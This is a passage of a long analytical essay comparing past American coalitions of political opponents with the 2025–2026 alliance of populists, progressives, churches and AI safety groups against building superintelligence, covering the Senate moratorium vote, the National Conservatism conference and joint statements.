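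The demonstrators seem to have got only part of what they wanted. In November 2008, after Obama's election but before he took office, the Bush administration signed an agreement with Iraq that required American troops to leave by the end of 2011. Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads* reproduces the book's account of what followed. Obama had promised to withdraw in sixteen months but kept roughly to Bush's timetable. His officials then tried to extend the stay, and gave up only when Iraq refused the troops legal protection. In Afghanistan he raised troop numbers from about 35,000 to a peak of 100,000.

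People who had marched against Bush disagreed about what this record showed. In *What's Wrong With the U.S. Peace Movement* (2015), the economist Bryan Caplan concluded from the book that most Democratic demonstrators had really been opposing Republicans. A reader who had protested under Bush and stopped under Obama objected that he had opposed the invasion of Iraq and the escalation there, but never the withdrawal. He had always supported the war in Afghanistan, so he had nothing left to protest. Another reader compared the two presidents to two doctors, one who prescribed bloodletting and one who rejected it. He argued that a patient who knows no medicine may sensibly trust the second doctor without supervising him.

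The objections are reasonable for individuals but don't fit the timing well. Turnout fell sharply from 2007, while Bush was sending more troops to Iraq and a Democratic Congress was funding them. Heaney and Rojas don't accuse the Democrats of hypocrisy. They think many still disliked the war but trusted Obama to deal with it, and turned to health care, which party leaders had made the next priority. This explanation should worry the researchers in the AI alliance more than Caplan's does. Insincere allies might give themselves away early, but an ally who sincerely fears superintelligence and then concludes that a president he admires is dealing with the problem gives no such warning. He would also be making a mistake that the antiwar Democrats were not necessarily making. A president can withdraw troops if he wants to, so his intentions are good evidence about what will happen. But if the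 misalignment argument is right, no president's intentions are evidence that a superintelligence will stay under control.

The antiwar alliance ended before it achieved the policy it wanted. Congress considered antiwar bills but passed few of them. The United States did withdraw from Iraq, on terms Bush had negotiated, but the war in Afghanistan grew after the demonstrators had stopped protesting.

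It is less clear that the antiwar movement would have done better by keeping its distance from the Democrats. *Peace Nixed*, an article in Reason, quotes Heaney and Rojas describing a "useful alliance" from 2003 to 2006, and without it the rallies would have been far smaller. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against inequality, turned away offers of help from a Democratic campaign group and stayed small. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, had much closer ties to the Republicans than the antiwar movement had to the Democrats, according to a comparison from the book quoted in Econlib (2015). Good Authority's *What Happened to the Antiwar Movement* judges the Tea Party the most successful of the three, though the Tea Party also had rich donors who wanted lower taxes. Heaney and Rojas advise movements to raise money independently of party donors,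 to run more candidates against politicians who let them down, and to tell supporters that the work goes on after an election victory. They doubt that this would have saved the antiwar movement, because its main organisations worked harder to bring people out in 2007 and 2008 and fewer people came.

In the AI alliance, an ally on the left whose objection to the AI companies is partly an objection to Trump is a closer match to the antiwar Democrats than the populists are. The antiwar Democrats left the movement after their own party took power, and they mostly never opposed their own side's government. Steve Bannon and other populists opposed theirs from the start, because Trump was already president when they joined the alliance against superintelligence. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and promised responsible oversight of the same laboratories, the surveys suggest that the ally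 on the left might find a more urgent cause. For the populists, the corresponding danger is that Trump will say something they can interpret as agreement. Obama's record was ambiguous enough for a Democrat to see an antiwar president in it, and the book suggests that Democrats were more inclined than others to do so.

### Feminists and conservatives against pornography

In the early 1980s, two American movements wanted to drive pornography out of business. Religious conservatives objected that it showed sex outside marriage and encouraged lust, which they saw as a threat to the family. A group of feminists objected that it presented women as enjoying pain and humiliation, which they believed taught men to treat women as less than human and encouraged rape. The conservatives also opposed most feminist goals.

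In 1983 the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a model city ordinance that defined pornography as a violation of women's civil rights and allowed women to sue the people who made or sold it. The ordinance gave feminists and conservatives who opposed pornography a policy they could agree on. Conservatives had long relied on obscenity law, which the constitutional protection of free speech keeps narrow, and some hoped that civil lawsuits would avoid that limit.

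Drawing on movement archives, transcripts of congressional hearings and court briefs, Nancy Whittier's *Rethinking Coalitions* (2014) found much less cooperation between feminists and conservatives than critics at the time alleged. In Minneapolis, the first city to consider the anti-pornography ordinance, feminists did the campaigning. Only one conservative activist spoke for it, and he later retracted his statement. The council passed the ordinance, but the mayor vetoed it. In Indianapolis a few months later, Beulah Coughenour, a Republican councilwoman who opposed feminism, sponsored it. Conservative organisations filled the chamber for a crucial vote, while local feminists stayed away. MacKinnon helped with the wording and with finding witnesses, but mostly behind the scenes, and some councillors took her for a conservative.

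Both women knew that working together was risky. Coughenour told a journalist that she was "a world apart" from radical feminists and that working with them was "very dangerous". The two movements never protested together, even though both picketed or boycotted shops that sold the same magazines.

Whittier calls the feminists and conservatives "collaborative adversarial movements", meaning opponents who cooperate in a limited way on one goal. She doesn't consider them a coalition because, in her account, coalition partners have compatible outlooks, share contacts, agree on how to describe the problem and coordinate their work. She expects adversarial collaborations to be unstable, to damage the participants' standing with their own side and to produce laws that favour the stronger partner.

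The alliance between feminists and conservatives broke down because the law changed, while their separate reasons stayed the same. According to Public Seminar's *When did coalitional organizing between feminists and conservative women become impossible?* (2018), the mayor of Indianapolis signed the anti-pornography ordinance on 2 May 1984, and it was challenged in court almost immediately. Federal courts ruled it unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court let that judgment stand in 1986. The conservatives then went back to obscenity prosecutions and zoning rules, both of which the feminists opposed.

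By that time, both groups were also taking their case to the national government, where the conservatives were much better placed. Congress held 27 hearings on pornography between 1981 and 1991. Thirteen activists from each side testified, but 12 of the conservatives represented an organisation, compared with four of the feminists. The Attorney General's Commission on Pornography, which the Reagan administration set up in 1985, included conservative campaigners but no one from the feminist movement.

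From about 1984 to 1988, the conservatives also borrowed the feminists' language, and their witnesses told officials that pornography harmed women. One witness, Alan Sears, the commission's former executive director, gave Congress a list of harms in 1987 that included sexual harassment and the promotion of racial hatred alongside divorce, promiscuity and compulsive masturbation. He proposed stricter enforcement of obscenity law. A year later he described married men who caught diseases from other men in adult bookshops and infected their families. The conservatives had taken the word "harm" from the feminists' case and used it to support their own policy. Groups outside government filed forty briefs in eight Supreme Court cases about pornography during those years. Eleven came from religious conservatives who wanted tighter rules, and none came from anti-pornography feminists.

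The association did conservatives little harm, because hardly anyone in their own movement defended pornography. It did the antipornography feminists considerable harm. Other feminists called them censors, "anti-sex" and conservative, and MacKinnon repeatedly had to defend her work in Indianapolis. By the late 1980s they were isolated from the women's movement and of little further use to the conservatives. Their cooperation with conservatives was only one cause of this isolation. Many feminists had opposed them from the start out of concern for free speech or sexual freedom, and that dispute had already kept the large women's organisations away from the issue. Whittier thinks they were accused of an alliance with the right more because of their dealings with a conservative government than because of any contact with conservative groups.

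People in the AI alliance who accept the misalignment argument resemble the feminists in some ways. They supply much of the vocabulary, such as "safety" and "control", while their allies have more voters and better access to the White House. If Congress rejected a ban on superintelligence or a court struck it down, each partner could return to the law it had wanted before and still call it a safety measure. But the AI allies cooperate much more openly than MacKinnon and Coughenour did. They sign the same declarations and speak at the same events, so they may already have faced the complaints that MacKinnon tried to avoid by staying out of sight.

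Feminists and conservatives had more success with violence against women. Smith College's *Prof Whittier Uniting Foes Through Shared Goals*, an article about Whittier's later book *Frenemies*, says they found common ground only after others had accepted the issue as a matter of criminal justice. Congress passed the Violence Against Women Act in 1994 and has renewed it several times since. Conservatives already favoured policing and prosecution, so neither side depended on an unfamiliar legal theory that a court could reject. But the resulting law treated the violence mainly as crime, which suited conservatives better than it suited feminists who blamed the general subordination of women.

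### Conservatives against mass imprisonment

For much of the late twentieth century, Republicans competed to be tough on crime. Reason's *Conservatives Against Incarceration* describes how much they did to build the prison system that many of them later turned against. By 2016, Republican governors and legislators had passed laws to reduce imprisonment in Georgia, North Carolina, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas, according to Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016).

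*Prison Break*, by the Johns Hopkins political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles, describes how liberals and conservatives came to support prison reform for different reasons. Liberals objected mainly to racial injustice and the damage that long sentences did to poor neighbourhoods. Some conservatives wanted to spend less, some distrusted prisons as they distrusted other government bureaucracies, and evangelical Christians believed that offenders could be redeemed. In 2007, Texas legislators faced a forecast that the state would need about 17,000 more prison beds, and instead of building them put $241 million into treatment and alternatives to prison.

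Dagan and Teles doubted that arguments about cost or fairness would have persuaded conservatives if they had come from liberals. Conservatives listened to people whose loyalty they did not question, such as Chuck Colson, a former aide to President Nixon who had been to prison and then founded a Christian ministry for prisoners. *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, The Federalist's 2016 interview with Teles, covers "transpartisanship", in which each side keeps its own ideology and uses it to reach a common policy. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and trusted insiders spread it.

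It also helped that crime had been falling since the early 1990s, because a politician who voted for shorter sentences ran little risk of losing an election over it.

The alliance for criminal justice reform won a federal law under Trump, though many people had expected it to fail once the Republican Party had a leader who disagreed. In July 2016, Frum interviewed Teles about how Trump's rise might end conservative support for reform (*The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*, 2016). A federal bill, the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act, had backers in both parties that year but never reached a vote on the Senate floor. In December 2018 Trump, who had campaigned on law and order, signed the First Step Act, which included several of the same ideas. It shortened some mandatory sentences for drug offences, allowed prisoners serving sentences under older crack cocaine laws to apply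 for reductions, and let many others earn time towards early release. The Senate passed it by 87 votes to 12 and the House by 358 to 36. Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, whose father had served time in a federal prison, had lobbied hard for it inside the White House.

Then the number of murders in the United States rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest one-year increase since national records began. Some conservatives changed their position quickly. Ron DeSantis, who had voted in Congress for an early version of the First Step Act, called the law a "jailbreak bill" in 2023 and promised to repeal it while running against Trump for the Republican nomination. Trump had advertised the act during the 2020 Super Bowl, but his 2024 campaign called for executing drug dealers. Louisiana had passed one of the most ambitious reform packages in 2017 with support from both parties, but in 2024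 it abolished parole for most people convicted of new crimes.

Here the policy became law before circumstances changed. Congress left the First Step Act in force through the rise in crime and the 2024 election, even as much of the enthusiasm behind it faded. The most likely reason is that repeal needs both chambers and the president, or enough votes to override a veto, and very few members of Congress make a priority of undoing a law they helped to pass. That protection is much weaker where one party controls the whole government and wants to act, as in Louisiana.

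The First Step Act offers the AI alliance limited encouragement, because a ban on superintelligence would work differently. Much of what the Act does cannot be undone, because prisoners have already gone home early. A ban would depend, year after year, on officials who inspect data centres and on presidents who are prepared to punish American companies. A government that disliked the ban could leave it on the books and stop enforcing it. Even the First Step Act needed officials to carry it out, and the Bureau of Prisons did not issue its final rule on earned time until January 2022, more than three years after Trump signed the law.

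### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some alliances last because the partners never have to discuss their reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle took his example from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The two groups don't need to persuade each other or even meet. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, since the Baptists supply a public justification and the bootleggers supply money and political effort. Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. His best example from environmental policy is a 1977 American law that made every new coal-fired power station install expensive equipment to clean its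 smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the west.

The alliance between bootleggers and Baptists is stable because a bootlegger's profit doesn't depend on what Baptists believe. Yandle lists things that might still break it up, including new technology, population shifts and voters discovering that a rule harms them more than it helps them. The moral argument may also have to change. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), the economist Susan Dudley drew on her experience under several administrations and found that which arguments win depends heavily on who is in office.

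The drawback of this stability is that the bootleggers care about the details of the rule. They want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but would oppose a ban on drinking it. An AI rule that bootleggers support would probably be a licence that large companies can afford and new competitors can't. Such a rule might last for decades and still allow the licensed companies to build superintelligence. Fewer people would profit from an outright ban, so it would have to rely more on its Baptists.

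### How far four cases go

These cases are not a random sample. Whittier picked the opponents of pornography because they were the best-known example of strange bedfellows, and Heaney and Rojas studied the largest American peace movement since Vietnam. Dagan and Teles wrote about conservative prison reformers because the change was so surprising, and Yandle used his bootleggers to illustrate a theory. Alliances that quietly achieved something and dispersed, or collapsed before anyone noticed them, rarely attract a book. The cases can therefore show how an alliance breaks up or survives, but not how often, and the 30 per cent chance of departure in the illustration with a hundred seats remains an assumption.

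Whittier cites a comparison of many case studies by Nella Van Dyke and Holly McCammon, who found that a coalition needed either compatible ideologies or a common threat. Most grew out of compatible ideologies, and even a threat did not bring together groups that were very far apart. By that standard, the alliance of Bannon, Sanders and the churches is unlikely. It may be an exception, perhaps because its members think the threat is unusually large. Or it may be closer to what Whittier describes, a set of opponents who share one demand and have not yet had to do much together. Signing a declaration takes little effort, and so far the alliance has had no law to defend or amend.

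The movements also differ from the campaign on AI because they dealt with war, pornography and prisons, which people could already see, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet. In each earlier case, the decisive event weakened a premise or removed a remedy. Events in the next few years could instead strengthen the reasons for opposing superintelligence. The rise in murders after 2019 made sentencing reform harder to defend, but a serious accident with an AI system that its makers could not stop might make a ban on superintelligence easier to defend.

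## 2025: the populist right joins in and critics doubt it will stay

The populist right and the AI safety groups won their first victory together in a fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package, with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Steve Bannon helped defeat the provision in the Senate, and two months later he and other populists attacked the AI industry at a conference in Washington. Press coverage of the conference led users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who accept the misalignment argument, to debate whether such allies would last.

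### The Senate fight over state AI laws

Supporters called the provision a moratorium. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. It argued that Congress needed time to write one set of rules, and that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets in the meantime. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Many Republicans also thought the country needed it to compete with China.

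Most of the opposition came after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants. States that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund. Opponents warned that the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme was also at risk (Axios, 2025), and the warning brought in people who had little interest in AI.

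The opponents had very different reasons. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June. Their letter, quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but objected to losing the power to protect their own citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI products, and her legislature would not meet again for two years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects statements from a dockworkers' union worried about automation, a road-safety group worried about driverless vehicles, a screenwriters' union, a church's media ministry and several children's charities.

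None of those statements mentions losing control of AI, and some of the reasons in them would not support a ban on superintelligence. For example, a governor's objection to Washington taking powers from the states is no reason to want Washington to ban a technology everywhere.

### Blackburn's compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the loudest Republican critic of the moratorium. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut it from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. News From The States reported that the exemptions were meant to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to copy a musician's voice without permission. Blackburn said she was "pleased", and dropped her plan to strike the moratorium from the bill.

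To qualify for an exemption, a state would have to show that its law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. More than 130 organisations pointed out that this condition could cancel the exemptions, because a law written to restrict chatbots burdens AI systems by design. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought even the ELVIS Act would fall under the ban.

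According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, phoned Bannon on Monday morning and asked for the first hour of his podcast. He told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original. The two men spent the day urging listeners to call the Senate, and Davis claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also promised Blackburn his audience's support if she backed out. She announced at eight that evening that she was backing out, and an hour later she filed an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium. Her office disputes that Bannon persuaded her.

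The Senate adopted the amendment at about four in the morning on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. That count greatly overstates the opposition to the provision, since Cruz voted against it himself once he had lost. A few hours earlier, Nguyen had counted 50 votes for the amendment, from every Democrat and three Republicans (Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul). Susan Collins of Maine then made it 51. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, the amendment would have had only 50 votes and failed on a tie. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" had she not withdrawn, Sentinel Colorado reported.

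For a day, a leading opponent of the moratorium supported it without having changed her mind about AI, because Cruz had offered to protect the people she was worried about. The compromise contained nothing for anyone who feared losing control of AI. Until 2030, states could not have enforced a law requiring companies to test their most capable systems for dangerous behaviour. When an ally has a separate reason for backing a policy, opponents can win her over by addressing only that reason, and the rest of the coalition then loses her vote.

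Blackburn came back because the exemptions were defective, so her return is only weak evidence that such allies are reliable. She explained in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She might therefore accept a moratorium once Congress had passed those laws. This is a prediction, since nobody has offered her that deal, but the federal AI bill she wrote later is built on the same concerns.

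Within a day, other opponents had found the flaw in the compromise and publicized it. This is an advantage of a mixed coalition, because many people check the terms that one member is offered, and some of them know the relevant law better than she does. But these opponents mostly checked whether the exemptions worked for children and artists. If the wording had been sound, the children's charities would have had less to complain about, and the campaign would have had to rely more on the governors and the unions.

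This kind of fight was also unusually easy for a mixed alliance, because its members had only to agree that one provision was bad, and four Republicans were enough to defeat it. A law against superintelligence would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and its supporters would have to agree on a text. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute credited Bannon and Davis with the victory, which suggests that the safety groups depended heavily on allies who had opposed the provision for other reasons. Davis's own complaints were that "AI oligarchs" would steal copyrighted work, harm children for profit and silence conservatives.

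### What the populists said at the National Conservatism conference

About 1,200 people registered for the National Conservatism conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right, in Washington in early September 2025. Speakers included senators and senior members of the administration. Nguyen reports in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half of the panels dealt with technology and that almost every speaker distrusted the industry. Some thought AI could be useful if harnessed properly, while others expected it to end in "civilizational suicide".

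Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, kept closest to the misalignment argument. In his talk, which he published on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he claimed that superintelligence would ruin five things conservatives care about, and he put human survival first. He covered the argument's first step, that developers do not know how to align a trained system with human interests, and estimated the probability of extinction at well over 50 per cent. He did not explain why a system with the wrong goals would resist correction, the step needed to show that it would be a danger to everyone and not just a faulty product. For that he relied on the warnings of scientists and company heads.

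He then said that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" by extinction because they found it speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on the damage AI would do to education, work, marriage and religion if humanity survived. Some of these complaints are easier to satisfy than others. On education, he asked whether the companies would train AI tutors to teach Christian and family values or "Bay Area leftist" ones. A company could answer that by selling a conservative tutor. But a conservative chatbot would still take people's jobs, and a conservative AI girlfriend would still compete with marriage. On religion, Miller described superintelligence as a false god that its makers hoped to summon, and a machine that recited scripture would do little to reassure someone who believed that.

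Miller returned to the misalignment argument when he discussed China. He said that the United States and China were racing off a cliff, because nobody could control a superintelligence and it would therefore be the only winner. He called for a global shutdown, backed by treaties and by a campaign to treat the developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

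Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, also rejected the race with China in remarks Nguyen quotes, but for a different reason. He said the government was asking Americans to give up everything to win, including "a happier future for your children and grandchildren". He wanted conservatives to learn from labour unions, which have long experience of technological change. His argument concerns what AI would do to families and work even if it obeyed its makers perfectly, so it could still apply if the control problem were solved. However, a government might address much of it with protections for workers and parents.

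In his closing remarks, Bannon granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but called its downside a bottomless pit that nobody understood, which is close to a fear of losing control. He added that he did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans. After the Senate vote in July, he had said that he was not against AI, only unregulated AI "driven by four people", whom he named as Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and David Sacks. Taken literally, the July statement is a demand for regulation and different people in charge. His remark about the downside goes further, and the two statements do not show which concern he would put first if they conflicted.

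Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence and data company Palantir, tried a friendlier message in the same building. He agreed that Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in artificial general intelligence, but he called AI "a uniquely American phenomenon" that could promote American values and help entrepreneurs. He was asking the audience to accept the technology while rejecting the culture they disliked. Nguyen thought he persuaded almost nobody, although he was speaking minutes after Miller had denounced his industry to his face.

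### Would a conservative AI satisfy them?

When a LessWrong user posted excerpts from the Verge article, another asked in dismay whether they really had to ally with these people. Someone replied that the United States had allied with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The commenter dr_s objected that these allies would be unreliable. He thought many of their complaints came down to AI systems having "woke" values, which Musk's chatbot Grok was already an attempt to remove. He predicted that if a major AI company produced a model that preached reactionary politics, most of these critics would be satisfied and the rest would be too few to matter. He thought Altman would make such a model if his company's survival depended on it.

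Judging by a list of a dozen complaints that another commenter drew from the article, dr_s exaggerated how much of the hostility was about political bias. Only one complaint, that technology companies suppress conservative ideas, would disappear if AI became politically conservative. A second, that disloyal executives rule without accountability, might become less pressing if the executives changed their politics too. The others included unemployment, addiction, damage to children's thinking, sexual chatbots, the attack on religion and the destruction of humanity.

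His broader claim holds up better. He said measures unrelated to safety could appease many of the critics, much as making AI politically correct could appease some liberals. Age limits would address much of the complaint about children, and a company can withdraw a sexual chatbot. None of these measures would reveal a superintelligent system's goals.

Grok was the nearest thing to a test. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who also spoke at the conference, told Nguyen that social conservatives who used a chatbot at all would have chosen Grok, because they trusted it. Then Musk's company released what Ball called "hentai sex bots", cartoon companions for sexual conversation, and Musk lost their goodwill. Their initial trust supports dr_s, since a politically congenial owner did win it, but the company lost it quickly by offending them in another way, which shows that they wanted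 more than congenial politics.

But Ball was describing which chatbot people preferred, and someone can trust Grok and still want superintelligence banned. The episode also did not test the prediction that the critics would drop their opposition if a company got both the politics and the morals right.

It probably underestimates those whose objection is religious. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on his podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things a person could attempt. A superintelligence that preached Christianity might seem worse to him than a secular one. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for caution, thinks the right's concern rests mainly on the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Changing how a model talks about politics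 would not meet that objection. It is much less clear how many voters on the right hold this belief firmly enough to act on it.

### Loyalty to Trump as a "single point of failure"

Miller asked dr_s how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI. dr_s replied that he was relying on the quotations in the article and on how the movement had behaved on other issues. He accepted that some individuals would stick to their principles, but said an alliance with a movement depends on what most of its members do. He thought personal loyalty to Trump mattered more to them than ideology, which in his view made Trump a "single point of failure". If Trump decided that AI was good, a large share of the allies would leave together.

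Miller's question was fair, because a few striking quotations are a poor sample of millions of voters. But his own evidence had the same weakness, because it came from people who had chosen to attend a conference for activists, writers and officials. Such people tend to have firmer opinions than the voters they claim to represent. Other participants also pointed out that Miller had belonged to the AI safety community long before the conference, so his talk could not show what ordinary conservatives thought.

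The Senate fight offers some evidence on both sides. Republicans seldom defied Trump in 2025, yet 17 governors and 37 attorneys general, many of them Republicans, opposed a provision his advisers wanted. At the conference, speakers attacked the AI race although Trump had backed the industry's largest building projects. But Trump did not publicly support the moratorium in the hours before the vote. Lobbyists had expected a statement from him at one in the morning, and Republican senators were still waiting for it at three. Cruz told the Senate that the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar, despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

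So nobody learned that night what would have happened if Trump had spoken. The people trying to save the moratorium evidently thought a statement from him would bring wavering Republicans into line, and Davis seems to have agreed, since he asked for silence. Both sides were therefore acting on a belief much like dr_s's, at least about senators. One reason for that belief, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nguyen, was that many Republicans feared Trump would support a primary challenger against them.

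Allen described how the same thing might work among voters. People look to politicians for signals about what to think, he told Woolf, and Trump was signalling that the heads of the technology companies were "the good guys". He thought that Blackburn, Greene and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were sending the opposite signal to people who looked up to them. If he is right, Trump is the strongest influence on the movement's voters but not the only one. This fits what happened later in 2025, when the White House tried to put limits on state AI laws into a defence bill. Three Republican governors, Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, criticised the attempt, as Justin reported. That was stronger evidence than the July vote, because by then the White House had taken a side. But governors have state powers to protect under any president, so their resistance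 is weak evidence about voters who had no such stake. A harder test came in September 2026, when Trump openly took the companies' side on the danger itself.

dr_s did not object to religious or conservative allies in general. He said he would certainly work with the Catholic Church, which he trusted to be "fairly coherent" because human dignity was one of its core principles, and with American Christian groups whose main motive was their faith. The Church also has a single leader, so his reason cannot be that power there is spread more widely. It must be that a pope is bound by a body of teaching that he did not write and cannot easily reverse. That is plausible, but it too is a prediction. A body of teaching may also allow more than one policy. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they did not want to see "the AI revolution slowing" and wanted it to accelerate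 responsibly.

### Does the reason matter if the ally wants to stop?

Miller's practical argument was that these allies had power. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and advisers who dismissed AI safety, such as Sacks, already had Trump's attention. Miller thought conservatives who wanted an AI pause or a treaty were the best people to oppose those advisers. One sceptic answered that the populists were weaker than the tech right and useful only as tie-breakers when Democrats already agreed. The July vote supports both arguments, because the moratorium's opponents needed a tie-breaker, but it doesn't show that the same people could get a ban through Congress.

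Some participants thought the allies' reasons hardly mattered. One said he would be content if people supported an end to building artificial general intelligence "for whatever reason". On this view, allies don't have to agree about technical research or how to share the wealth AI produces. dr_s replied that an alliance needs at least moderate trust that the shared interest will last, unless the aim is only to gain as much time as possible before the other side defects.

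His exception matters because an ally who leaves after two years may still have been worth having if delay is valuable in itself, as it gives researchers more time to work on the control problem. Blocking the moratorium was a gain of this kind, since states remained free to legislate in the meantime. But the White House returned with a similar proposal within months, so even a purely defensive victory needed allies who would help again. Another objection was that some policies require more than one country. One commenter, who favoured global limits on computing power, doubted that nationalists, some of whom wanted to leave the United Nations, would ever support an agreement with China to impose them. Miller had asked his conference audience for such treaties, but Bannon has since preferred to cut China off from American chips, so the doubt looks justified on this point.

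### Objections to stigmatizing the people who build AI

Kaj Sotala, a longstanding LessWrong contributor, objected to what Miller had said to win his audience. He had expected to like the talk, because he approved of appealing to conservatives through their own values, but he thought it mostly demonized everyone connected with AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had included "Rationalists", the name for the community around LessWrong, among the people he said worship superintelligence as a god. Sotala expected that listeners who believed this would discount the researchers who had done the most work on the danger.

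Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that society would have to stigmatize anyone associated with building artificial general intelligence. He called this "the main lever of social power that we have". He thought technical safety research would not slow the companies down and often made them look responsible. When Sotala asked why he had used partisan language if he wanted to keep the issue out of party politics, Miller said he was choosing arguments for each audience. He would talk to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and to liberals about economic inequality.

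Sotala accepted that method but not the way Miller had used it. He disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies want people to have their most important relationships with machines, arguing that most of the leading chatbots refused sexual role-play and that OpenAI had seemed surprised when users became attached to an older model. Another commenter offered Meta as a counterexample, which Sotala partly accepted. He suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about what chatbots were doing to relationships, which would have made the same point while presenting liberals as allies. He also feared that liberals who heard AI described as a liberal project might start to defend it.

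This last fear has so far not come true among prominent figures. A year after the talk, Bernie Sanders and Bannon were both calling for curbs on AI at the same event. Sotala's point about accuracy doesn't depend on any prediction. A supporter who joined because of a false claim about the companies could leave on learning it was false.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Miller's conduct more than to the alliance. He said that Miller's posts on X were full of insults and sneering, and that their aggression broke any reasonable standard of discussion. He had also accused Miller of calling for violence, but after searching he found no clear example and said he might be wrong. Miller replied that he had never called for violence, that strong words are not aggression, and that X was a place for influence rather than careful reasoning. As an example of real aggression, he mentioned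 the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, which happened around the time of the exchange. Another participant told Habryka that he was rude on X himself.

Stigma could help in the way Miller hoped. If building superintelligence became shameful, companies would find it harder to hire, and the rule against it would not depend on one law or one president. That would suit the misalignment argument, provided people condemned the act whoever committed it. But Miller's talk attached much of the shame to who the builders were. He described them as liberal atheists from the San Francisco area, and his last sentence warned against letting "our political enemies" summon dangerous demons. A listener persuaded by that sentence would object much less if his political friends took over the project. dr_s saw the same weakness in the audience, and here a speaker who fully accepted the misalignment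 argument was encouraging it. Anton Leicht had warned of a similar risk, that borrowed grievances could take over a safety movement.

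## Joint statements that leave the reasons open, October 2025 to May 2026

At the National Conservatism conference, Geoffrey Miller gave conservatives reasons tailored to them for opposing superintelligence, and he planned to give liberals different ones. Organisers of a joint statement don't have to do this, because people can sign a demand for whatever reasons they already have. Between October 2025 and May 2026, AI safety groups and an organisation founded by one of them gathered signatures for three such statements, and Steve Bannon signed all three. The last asked for much less than the first, and a government could have met its demand while companies went on building superintelligence.

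### Three demands

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the first text, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral and former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. FLI later counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition that the campaign group Ekō ran with the same wording.

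The second text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, followed a meeting that FLI held in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026. About 90 people came, among them church leaders, union representatives, conservative broadcasters and progressives who had once urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to a report in The Verge that is also on the website of the Institute for Family Studies, another participant, as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They ratified 33 principles, which FLI published on 4 March. The declaration's site now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

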